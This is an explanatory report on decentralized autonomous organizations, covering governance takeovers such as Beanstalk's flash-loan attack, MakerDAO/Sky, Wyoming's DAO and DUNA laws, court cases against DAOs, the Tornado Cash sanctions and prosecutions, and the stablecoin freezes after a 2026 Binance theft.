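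Build Finance, a DAO formed in 2020 to fund new ventures, lost its treasury this way in February 2022. Someone accumulated a large number of its BUILD tokens and proposed giving themselves the power to create more. The first proposal failed, but the second passed. The new controller issued more than a billion tokens, so the other members could not outvote them, and sold off the DAO's holdings. They moved the proceeds, about 160 ether or 470,000 dollars, through services that obscure where money comes from. Members asked for the funds back without success. As in The DAO, the contracts had run as written, but there was no fork to return the investors' money.

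The attacker at Build Finance had to acquire tokens and risk losing money on them. Two months later, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, using votes borrowed through a flash loan. The borrower must take out and repay a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender needs no collateral.

Once a proposal was a day old, Beanstalk let a two-thirds majority carry it out immediately. An attacker submitted a proposal and waited. Then, in one transaction, they borrowed about a billion dollars' worth of tokens, deposited them to gain votes, passed the proposal, took the protocol's assets and repaid the loans. Born and colleagues cite a report that $182 million was drained. People had a day to read the proposal, but no time to respond once the attacker had the votes.

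Many DAOs prevent flash-loan attacks by counting the tokens each voter held before voting began, but an attacker can still buy tokens before then. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying votes on the open market. They found no such attack on a DAO that made voters lock up their tokens, because an attacker could not sell before the price fell.

But locking created a new kind of concentration, in which intermediaries hold many of the votes. At Curve, an exchange protocol, members get the most votes and the largest share of profits if they lock their tokens for four years. Many prefer to give their tokens to Convex, a service that locks them permanently and issues a tradable token in return. Convex keeps the votes and passes most of the profits to its customers. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex had 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46%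 at Frax, another protocol.

Sometimes a DAO's defense against a malicious proposal depends on someone noticing in time. Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to one, but a prominent member raised the alarm and others voted against it at the last minute. In August 2026 Binance reported that its security team had helped stop a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's $1.2 million treasury. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, wrote that fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect.

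### MakerDAO, from 2014 to Sky

The Danish entrepreneur Rune Christensen started MakerDAO in 2014, and its dollar stablecoin, DAI, began trading on Ethereum in December 2017. Much of its routine work needs no staff. Suppose the contract requires collateral worth at least 150% of the loan, and a borrower deposits ether worth 300 dollars. She could borrow up to 200 DAI but takes 150, which the contract creates for her. If ether falls by 30%, her collateral is worth 210 dollars, or 140% of the loan. Anyone can then collect a reward for triggering a sale of enough collateral to cover the debt. If she repays in time, the contract destroys the DAI and releases her ether.

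People who held the governance token, MKR, set the terms of these loans, including which assets to accept, how much collateral to require and what interest to charge. They first held a non-binding poll, then an executive vote that changed the contracts. Executive proposals stayed open until they gathered enough votes, so delegates had to keep watching them. The contracts also relied on oracles for the price of ether.

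Staff prepared many of these decisions. The Maker Foundation, formed in 2018, at first paid for much of the programming. Later the DAO paid specialist teams called core units. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank trapped 3.3 billion dollars of Circle's reserves for USDC, and the price of USDC fell as low as 87 cents. MakerDAO held about 3.1 billion USDC as backing for DAI. Born and colleagues recount that its risk team proposed emergency limits, including cutting the amount of DAI people could create from USDC each day from 950 million to 250 million. Voters approved the package and it took effect within 48 hours. The DAO acted quickly because it had experts to write the proposal and voters ready to trust them.

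MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in August 2024 and introduced a new stablecoin (USDS) and governance token (SKY). By the end of 2025 it was one of the largest stablecoin issuers, but its founder still had enough influence to cause a crisis.

Sky's stUSDS pool lends depositors' USDS to people who pledge SKY. On 26 October 2026, a wallet tied to Christensen borrowed $1 million against SKY, less than a week before his company went bankrupt, according to *Wallet tied to Sky founder borrowed $1M days before his company collapsed* (Wise, 2026). By late November, borrowers had taken 99.99% of the pool's $158.7 million, so depositors could not withdraw. A multisig linked to Christensen owed about $77.1 million, or 48% of the debt, according to *Rune-Linked Debt Leaves Sky’s stUSDS Pool 99.99% Utilized* (EconoTimes, 2026).

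Sky's Core Facilitator, a staff role, proposed an unscheduled vote on sending 25 million USDS to the Sky Frontier Foundation to repay debt, according to CoinLab's *Sky proposes emergency vote on $25M amid stUSDS stress* (2026). Christensen provided much of the relief. He repaid about $69 million and sold most of his tokens to the financial firm Galaxy, according to EconoTimes' *Sky Co-Founder Rune Christensen Repays $69 Million* (2026). Depositors had faced about two weeks of restricted withdrawals. Because SKY tokens carry votes, the private sale presumably also transferred a large block of voting power.

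### Closures and disputes

Low turnout can also stop a DAO from closing. Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than six billion dollars, asked its members in September 2026 to approve "an orderly wind down" after a series of security failures. The ballot had only two votes on the day it was due to close, according to *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid 'looting' claims* (Harrison, 2026). The quorum of three billion tokens was high enough to deter anyone from buying control, but it also kept the members from shutting the project down. The project then cut the quorum to 300 million tokens, worth about 26,000 dollars, and the proposal passed in October, according to *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026).

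In other DAOs, the founding team or a foundation has suspended voting. The team behind Jupiter, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, paused its DAO's votes in June 2025 for the rest of the year. On 6 November 2026 the Algorand Foundation, which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced that it would indefinitely suspend xGov, a program in which members proposed community grants and voted on them, from 6 December. *Algorand基金會暫停xGov計畫 不再研議解除ALGO供給上限、質押獎勵保留* (品傳媒, 2026) reports that the foundation closed the discussion forum the same day and ended an advisory council formed only that January. The blockchain kept running, but its users could no longer vote on how the foundation spent its money. The foundation cited changed priorities and new leadership.

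The dispute at Aave was about what the DAO owned. In December 2025 some delegates objected that fees from the Aave website were going to Aave Labs, the founding company, instead of to the DAO's treasury. Token holders then rejected a proposal for the DAO to take over the brand. Votes can change Aave's contracts, but a trademark or web domain needs an owner that courts and registrars recognize. In October 2026 Aave proposed a Cayman Islands foundation with no members to hold the trademarks, domains and code for the DAO (Jones, 2026, *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*).

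## Does the law allow a company that no person controls?

Most legal forms a DAO could adopt assume that people are in charge. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) departed from this by letting founders register a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners normally risk only what they invest, and hand its management to a smart contract. Less than a year later, the legislature amended the law to require human control.

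### A company managed by a smart contract

The 2021 act offered two kinds of DAO company. The articles of organization, the company's founding document, could describe it as "member managed" (an LLC's members are its owners) or "algorithmically managed". If the articles did not specify, the law treated the company as member managed. In an algorithmically managed company, the smart contract managed the company unless the company's own documents provided otherwise. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), a list of frequently asked questions, gave the option of algorithmic management as the difference between a DAO and a standard LLC.

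Suppose a programmer had written a contract that lent out stablecoins at rates set by its code. To register it as an LLC, she would have filed articles containing the contract's public address and a warning that members might have fewer rights than in other LLCs. She would also have paid $100 and appointed a registered agent, someone in Wyoming who accepts court papers for the company. The company needed at least one member, but the act did not require that member to be the programmer, or even to be human. After that, the contract could have made loans without anyone's approval.

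The member would have had little power. The act defined a membership interest only for member-managed companies, and only their members could dissolve the company by majority vote. If the articles and the smart contract conflicted, the contract generally prevailed. For example, if the articles let members withdraw their money after 30 days but the code made them wait 90, they would have had to wait 90. The National Law Review's *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race with Wyoming* (2023) observes that this made the contracts binding in law as well as in practice.

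The act still left people some ways to intervene. An algorithmically managed company could form only if its contracts could be upgraded. This excluded immutable contracts like those at the core of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money comes from. But the act did not specify who had to hold the upgrade key. The secretary of state could dissolve a company that no longer had a lawful purpose, and a company also had to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no actions for a year. The programmer's lending company could probably have avoided dissolution for inactivity by continuing to lend, because the clause did not require a human decision.

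### The natural-person clause

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed the purely algorithmic option in March 2022. These are the main differences between the two texts.

| | 2021 act | After the 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who manages the company** | Members, or the smart contract | Members, or members together with smart contracts |
| **Whether the company's documents can provide otherwise** | Yes | The legislature deleted this exception |
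| **Which contracts must be upgradable** | Those underlying an algorithmically managed company | All contracts that any DAO company uses |
| **Where members can vote to dissolve** | Only in member-managed companies | In all DAO companies |
| **If no natural person has control** | No provision | Ground for dissolution |
| **If every member has withdrawn** | No provision in the DAO act | Ground for dissolution |
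| **Who can force dissolution on the listed grounds** | The secretary of state, for lack of a lawful purpose | A court, if any interested party petitions |

The new clause requires a DAO to dissolve when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The clause about members prevents Wyoming DAO companies from using the arrangement Bayern proposed in 2014, in which software would run an LLC after its last member left.

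The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, a summary of the 2022 act, presents the change in management as a clarification, since members and algorithms can share the work in different proportions. Legislative staff added the petition as a backup in case "no natural human remained in control of the DAO", according to their comments on a January draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022). That draft sent the petition to the secretary of state, who had 90 days to respond. The committee adopted the staff's alternative, which sent petitions to a court, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2022).

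A practical reason to want a human in charge is that if a member abuses the LLC form, a court can set aside limited liability and hold that member responsible. The National Law Review points out that in a company run entirely by a smart contract, responsibility might end with the contract, which cannot pay damages or go to prison. That would give dishonest founders extra protection.

The legislature did not define "control", although Christopher Allen, who directs the nonprofit Blockchain Commons, had asked lawmakers to clarify it in October 2021. In *Wyoming DAO Verbal Testimony*, he suggested that someone should have a specific power, such as the power to dissolve the DAO. The clause is easy to apply to a company where one person has the upgrade key, but harder to apply to a DAO where thousands of people vote and none has a majority. On a strict reading, no natural person controls such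 a DAO, so the law would dissolve the most decentralized companies first. A court would more likely accept control by people acting together, since the act also provides for majority votes.

The upgrade rule covers every smart contract "utilized by" a DAO, which could include contracts that other people wrote. A company that traded on an exchange whose contracts cannot be changed might therefore break the rule even if it could change all of its own code.

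Dissolution would not necessarily stop the software. A court that finds one of the listed grounds must order the company dissolved, and the company must then file a statement of intent to dissolve. If nobody controls the company, it isn't clear who would sign that statement. The smart contract would keep running on its blockchain unless someone used an upgrade key to stop it. The members would lose the company's legal protection for anything the contract did afterwards, but the contract could still hold and move money.

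Later amendments did not change these clauses. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) defined the public address that a DAO must register and required the company to amend its articles when the address changes. Counsel Stack's copy of the current code still contains the management clause, which requires members and upgradable contracts (*Wyoming § 17-31-109*, 2026), the natural-person clause (*Wyoming § 17-31-114*, 2026), and the minimum of one member (*Wyoming § 17-31-105*, 2026).

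Tennessee's 2022 law followed Wyoming's original model, and the National Law Review found in May 2023 that it still allowed a "smart-contract managed" organization and had no natural-person clause. Utah's 2023 law requires by-laws and does not provide for management by smart contract. It protects members from most of a DAO's debts, but those who vote against using the treasury to pay a court judgment can be liable for part of it, in proportion to their share of the votes. If a DAO refused to pay a $1 million judgment, a member with 2% of the votes who had voted against paying could owe $20,000.

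### American CryptoFed, the first Wyoming DAO

American CryptoFed DAO registered on 1 July 2021, the day the act took effect. Its founders planned a currency that would resist inflation and trade without human intervention. Even so, the Wyoming Tribune Eagle's *Wyoming Bill Paves Way for Cryptocurrency Groups, Others* identified Scott Moeller as chief executive and Xiaomeng Zhou as chief operating officer.

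In September 2021 American CryptoFed applied to the SEC to register two tokens, a stable currency called Ducat and a governance token called Locke. Applicants have to disclose their executives' pay, their largest owners and their audited accounts. The company said that as a DAO it had no hierarchy, directors or management, and no assets or income to audit.

According to the SEC's *Initial Decision* (2023), Moeller and Zhou said they were officers only for the purpose of dealing with the agency, but an administrative law judge was unconvinced. The SEC's enforcement lawyers produced evidence that the organizers and others had been promised or given compensation and that the company had significant contracts. In two days of testimony, Moeller told his questioners more than sixty times to "talk to Zhou". The company was still considering which blockchain to use. Its business was a plan that the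 organizers were still developing, and there was no smart contract that could have managed it.

The judge suspended the registration because the company had left out audited accounts and a lawyer's opinion that the tokens were legal. She did not need to decide whether code can manage a company. Lawyers at the SEC (2023) later argued that the application was also misleading because it described American CryptoFed as operating as a DAO. The commissioners never ruled on that argument. The SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026), dated 2 February, cited changes in crypto regulation, let the company withdraw its applications and dismissed the case as moot. The commissioners took no position on whether the tokens were securities.

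Wyoming had 130 active DAO companies by the end of 2021, according to testimony by the deputy secretary of state. The law firm Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* reported that none of the best-known DAOs had registered there by July 2022, and that Tennessee had fewer than five registrations. Kramer Levin could not tell how many of the registered companies were operating as DAOs.

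### DAOs with no legal form

Most DAOs at that time had no legal form. As Kramer Levin explains, American law usually treats such a group as a general partnership. People can form one by running a business together for profit, even if they never register it or think of themselves as partners. Each partner is personally liable for the debts of the business.

Suppose a DAO with a treasury of $1 million loses a lawsuit and owes $3 million. If it is an LLC, the winner can normally collect only the $1 million. If it is a general partnership, the winner can pursue any partner they can identify for the other $2 million, including someone who owns $50 worth of tokens. That partner could ask the others to pay their share, but might know them only by their blockchain addresses.

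The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, tested this area of law when it sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. A company called bZeroX had built a protocol for trading with borrowed money and handed control of it to the DAO in 2021. The CFTC alleged that the company's two founders had told users the transfer would put the protocol beyond the reach of regulators. On the same day it sued the DAO, it fined the company and the founders $250,000 for offering such trading illegally. It defined the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted.

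The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Crypto industry groups objected that this did not properly notify the people who might be liable. Federal judge William Orrick accepted the method and ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an association, but he also had the agency serve the two founders, who were known token holders.

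Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it permanently from trading and ordered its website closed. The case established that a regulator can take a DAO to court without first finding its members. It is weaker authority on who those members are, because no defendant contested the CFTC's definition. The judgment did not order individual voters to pay. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had dissented from the lawsuit, partly because she thought the definition discouraged people from taking part in governance by making them liable for voting.

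Users who had lost money when a hacker attacked the same protocol sued. In March 2023 a federal court in California ruled in their case that the DAO's token holders could be partners under California law. The National Law Review notes that each holder could then be personally liable for the whole amount.

A second case involved Lido, a DAO whose service pools customers' ether and earns rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's token, sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. In November 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. He read the complaint as describing an organization run by people, not just autonomous software. He let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken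 a meaningful part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged enough about its role.

Both rulings came before trial, so the courts had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The rulings still give token holders reason to be cautious. Under the reasoning in the Lido case, an investor who helps run a DAO takes on more legal risk than one who buys tokens and ignores the votes. That could further reduce voter turnout, which is already low in many DAOs.

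### A nonprofit with a hundred members

*Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), a research survey, found that DAO laws in several jurisdictions granted limited liability only to organizations that registered. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) later created a form with fewer formalities, usually called a DUNA. The act took effect on 1 July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, had supported the bill.

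A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose and chosen to come under the act. Their agreement can be in writing, or a court can infer it from their conduct. The association can own property and go to court in its own name, and members do not owe its debts merely because they are members or help to manage it. It can choose whether to appoint an agent to accept court papers. If a plaintiff cannot serve an agent or administrator, she can serve any member, so a plaintiff who can identify a member would not need to serve papers through a chat box.

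The association does not have to keep a list of its members, which protects their privacy but makes it hard to check that it has the minimum number of members. One person can easily open 100 blockchain addresses but still counts as only one member under the act.

A DUNA may run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose or set them aside for it. It cannot pay dividends, but members can still benefit financially if the business does well. The DUNA can pay people reasonable amounts for their services, which may include voting, and it can buy back membership interests if its rules allow. A buyback gives money to the members who sell and may raise the price of the remaining tokens. When a DUNA closes, any property left after it has paid its debts may also go to the members, unless its rules or other laws require otherwise.

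The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) modestly amended the original act from 1 July 2026. Previously, a DUNA that fell below 100 members had to dissolve unless it qualified as an ordinary Wyoming nonprofit association. Such a DUNA now converts to the ordinary form automatically unless its own rules provide otherwise, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026). Federal law can also determine who receives the property of a DUNA that closes.

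Some established DAOs have adopted the form. Uniswap's token holders voted in September 2025 to set up a DUNA called DUNI. American CryptoFed (2026) announced on 4 February, two days after the SEC dropped its case, that it was converting to a DUNA to become more decentralized.

In some respects, a DUNA can have less human control than Wyoming's DAO companies. The act has no natural-person clause, and an association's rules can make its technology "fully immutable". A DUNA does not need an administrator, and if the members do not choose one, the law does not treat any member as one. Companies as well as individuals can be members, so a DUNA could consist of 100 companies.

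But a DUNA's members keep powers that a smart contract does not have. Unless the association's rules provide otherwise, members can set its policy, sell its property or dissolve it by a majority of the votes cast. A court can also dissolve it. Suppose 100 people formed a DUNA around an immutable lending contract and appointed no administrator. They could not change the terms of the loans, but they could vote to dissolve the association. The contract would then go on lending with no legal entity behind it.

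## Did sanctions stop Tornado Cash, a program nobody could switch off?

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its deposit pools are among the best-known contracts that run with no upgrade key. On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury, prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The pools kept working, but most of their users left.

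### How the pools work

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that address receives and spends. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019 to make payments harder to trace. Each of its pools accepts deposits of a single size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether, so that the amount does not identify the depositor.

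Suppose a customer deposits 1 ether. Her software picks a random secret, calculates a kind of fingerprint from it and sends the fingerprint along with the ether. The contract adds the fingerprint to a public list. Some weeks later she opens a new address, and her software produces a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the unused fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to the new address. She has no privacy if she is the only depositor, but if 1,000 people have money in the pool, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right one.

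The new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some from the old address would link the two again. So most users go through a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small commission. The customer might receive 0.98 ether instead of 1. The contract pays her directly, so the relayer never holds her money.

At first the developers could change the pools' code. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, recounts how they gave up this power in 2020. They held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently immutable. (In such a ceremony, each participant adds random numbers to the proof system, so that nobody can forge a withdrawal unless all of them collude.)

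People still controlled the rest of the service. Somebody had to host the website, and the contract that kept the register of relayers could be changed. The developers set up a DAO with a governance token, TORN. Holders who locked up their tokens could vote on optional features and received part of the relayers' fees, but they had no power over the pools. An attacker who took full control of the DAO in May 2023 therefore could not touch users' deposits. The token's price fell by 40% and recovered after the attacker gave up control, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024).

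### What the sanctions changed

OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash and cited the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea. It put the website, 37 contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list.

Companies reacted quickly. Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses. GitHub, which hosted the developers' code, took it down and restored it after OFAC explained in September that people could still work with it. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) adds that major wallets disabled access or displayed warnings, and that some companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused those involving Tornado Cash.

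A determined user could still reach the pools with her own software. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83%. But from 9 August to 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth some $63 million.

The decline lasted. Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly averages on Ethereum before the sanctions, starting in January 2020, with weekly averages after them, up to December 2023.

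| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 |

Cristodaro and colleagues tracked Tornado Cash on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains until June 2025. They report that activity on each fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions. That estimate is probably too high for Ethereum. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week there before the sanctions, which would total about 500,000. Their table lists only about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025, so 3,800 looks more like a peak than an average.

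The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller Ethereum pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held less. However, the earlier period includes months when the pools were new and nearly empty, which lowers its average. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and continued to shrink. This is again inconsistent with their table. All deposits and withdrawals in a pool are the same size, so its balance is the number of deposits minus the number of withdrawals, multiplied by that size. In June 2025 the balances add up to about 148,000 ether, so Tornado Cash still held a great deal of money even though far fewer people were using it.

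Losing users also made the service less private for those who remained, because each depositor hides among the others. This gave people who did not fear the law a reason to leave too. It may help explain why usage fell on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies.

### Who would put the transactions in a block?

A user with her own software still needs someone to include her transaction in a block. Allen and colleagues describe censorship resistance as a blockchain's ability to stay available to users even when an adversary controls some of the computers that maintain it. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* found that after the sanctions, Ethermine, the mining pool whose members had voted for the DAO fork in 2016, stopped processing Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals.

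In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who put up ether as a guarantee of good behavior. Most validators get their blocks from builders, who choose the transactions. Relays pass these blocks to the validator whose turn it is, who usually takes the one that pays most without seeing its contents. Some relay operators promised to reject blocks that contained sanctioned transactions, but *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that all of their relays let some through.

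Other builders and relays made no such promise, so sanctioned transactions were usually just delayed. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of how people profit from the order of transactions, measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones.

A transaction waits longer as more builders refuse to include it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If the builders of 90% of blocks leave a transaction out, it has a one-in-ten chance of getting into each new block and waits ten blocks on average, or about two minutes. That delay is a nuisance for someone moving 100 ether but does not stop her. If every builder refuses the transaction and no validator includes it in a block of its own, it never goes through.

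By late 2023 Ethereum was close to the 90% case. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions had been rising for about a year after the sanctions. On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including such transactions. Among the large builders in the study, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions. It had built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February.

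Brownworth and colleagues argue that those who kept including Tornado Cash transactions did so on principle, because blocks with these transactions paid lower fees than blocks without them. This is weak evidence about motives because it compares whole blocks, and a builder with spare room in a block still earns slightly more by adding a transaction that pays a fee.

The nodes that check finished blocks could also have rejected any that contained Tornado Cash transactions, but this would have split the blockchain, and nobody attempted it. Researchers have since looked for ways to make it harder to exclude transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes making blocks invalid if builders persistently leave out eligible transactions.

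### Property that nobody can own

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. A Texas court ruled against them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the court accepted that the contracts were property and that the DAO had an interest in them because the contracts brought it revenue. On 26 November 2024, three appeals judges unanimously reversed that decision.

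OFAC had relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, who wrote the opinion, started from the ordinary meaning of "property", which is something a person can own. Owners have at least some control over a thing and can normally exclude others from it. Nobody could alter the pools, remove them or keep anyone out, and the sanctions had not stopped even the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. So the pools were not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

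The Treasury noted that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that these too must be things a person can own. He added that a contract needs at least two parties, and a user of an immutable pool deals only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, and the developers of Tornado Cash could do neither. Willett classed the pools as tools people use to provide a service, not as a service themselves, because they involve no human labor.

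The Treasury's better argument was that TORN holders profited from Tornado Cash's use. Those who locked their tokens received a share of relayers' fees, and more deposits meant more withdrawals for relayers to handle. Willett replied that these fees came from the relayer register, which was optional and could be changed, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner received them. This answers the legal point, but people can still make money from a program nobody owns by controlling something its users need.

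The decision also gives developers a reason to destroy any key that could shut out thieves, because the government may then have nothing to sanction. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology beyond sanctions, but thought it was up to Congress to change the law. His reasoning does not protect contracts that somebody can still change, including those of most large DAOs. He also left open whether Tornado Cash as a whole, with its DAO and developers, counts as an entity that OFAC can sanction.

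The price of TORN rose fivefold after the ruling, according to Baker McKenzie's *Price of TORN Token Quintuples After Fifth Circuit Reverses Lower Court* (2024). OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, but Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in deposits, withdrawals or new users over the next three months. They suggest the loss of trust outlasted the legal threat. However, three months is a short time, and some users may have moved to services the study did not cover.

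### The developers on trial

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after OFAC announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It found that criminals had laundered more than $2 billion through Tornado Cash and that he had continued to develop it until his arrest, according to the judiciary's announcement, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). The judges concluded that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people were depositing stolen ether, according to the translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*.

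A person can be responsible for building a program that he can no longer stop, so the Dutch and American courts answered different questions. Willett asked whether anyone could own or control the pools in 2022, while the Dutch judges asked what Pertsev had knowingly helped to do.

Pertsev appealed within days, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). A court later let him leave prison while he prepared his case, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. His lawyers considered using parts of Willett's opinion, which one of them called relevant in DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*. His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, discussed the case at Dutch Blockchain Week in 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) by the DeFi Education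 Fund, an industry advocacy group.

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

### A program with no bills to pay

The pools are the strongest case so far of a program that has outlasted its makers' control. They charge nothing, so there are no profits for anyone to claim. Nobody manages them, and nobody can stop them without changing Ethereum itself, as the DAO fork did. They cost nothing to maintain, because each user pays the network's fee for her own transaction and Ethereum's nodes store the code along with the rest of the blockchain. A pool that went unused for ten years could still accept a deposit, as long as Ethereum was running.

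But the pools are not a firm. They make no decisions beyond checking whether a proof is valid, and they buy nothing. A business that lost customers, as the pools did in 2022, might have lowered its prices, advertised, found a new web host or hired a lawyer. At Tornado Cash, people did that kind of work, including the developers, relayers and token holders, and they were the ones sanctions and prosecutors could reach.

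## Where can people freeze or cut off an on-chain organization?

After the 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, companies that had no part in running it turned its users away. Any DAO or AI agent on a blockchain depends on outsiders like these to some degree. A company may be able to freeze the tokens in the organization's treasury, key holders may be able to rewrite the contracts it uses, and a web host can switch off its servers. Each of these is a control point, meaning a key, service or company through which people can freeze, cut off or redirect the organization. People can have this power without being owners or managers. If a DAO keeps its savings in USDC, Circle can stop it from spending the money, even though Circle has no claim on the DAO's profits and no say in its decisions.

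### Stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin contract that permits freezes keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer from an address on it. The issuer adds an address by sending the contract a transaction signed with keys that the issuer controls. The balance remains on the ledger, but the owner can no longer use their private key to move it. Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

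Suppose a DAO has USDC and ether in its treasury, and its members vote to pay a programmer 50,000 USDC. If Circle has blocked the treasury's address, the vote is still valid and the DAO's contract still runs, but the USDC contract rejects the payment. The DAO can still spend its ether. Making the DAO's contract immutable would not help, because the list of blocked addresses is in the USDC contract. Circle froze USDC at Tornado Cash's addresses in this way, and it could have done the same to the USDC that MakerDAO held as backing for DAI.

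The biggest test of these powers came on 29 October 2026, when a thief took about $6.36 billion from Binance on ten blockchains. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft, the largest in cryptocurrency history, to a North Korean hacking unit. North Korea denies it. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives TRM's times for the freezes that followed. Ripple and World Liberty Financial, in the table below, issue smaller dollar stablecoins.

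| Who acted | What they froze | Time since the theft began |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 971.1 million USDT | 56 minutes |
| Circle | 823 million USDC | 59 minutes |
| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Arbitrum Security Council | Ether and ARB tokens worth about $30 million | 4 hours 3 minutes |

Tether soon blocked more addresses, bringing its share of the frozen funds to about 1.77 billion USDT. By 00:30 UTC, TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen, or 42% of what the thief had taken. Two hours later, Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the figure at about $3 billion.

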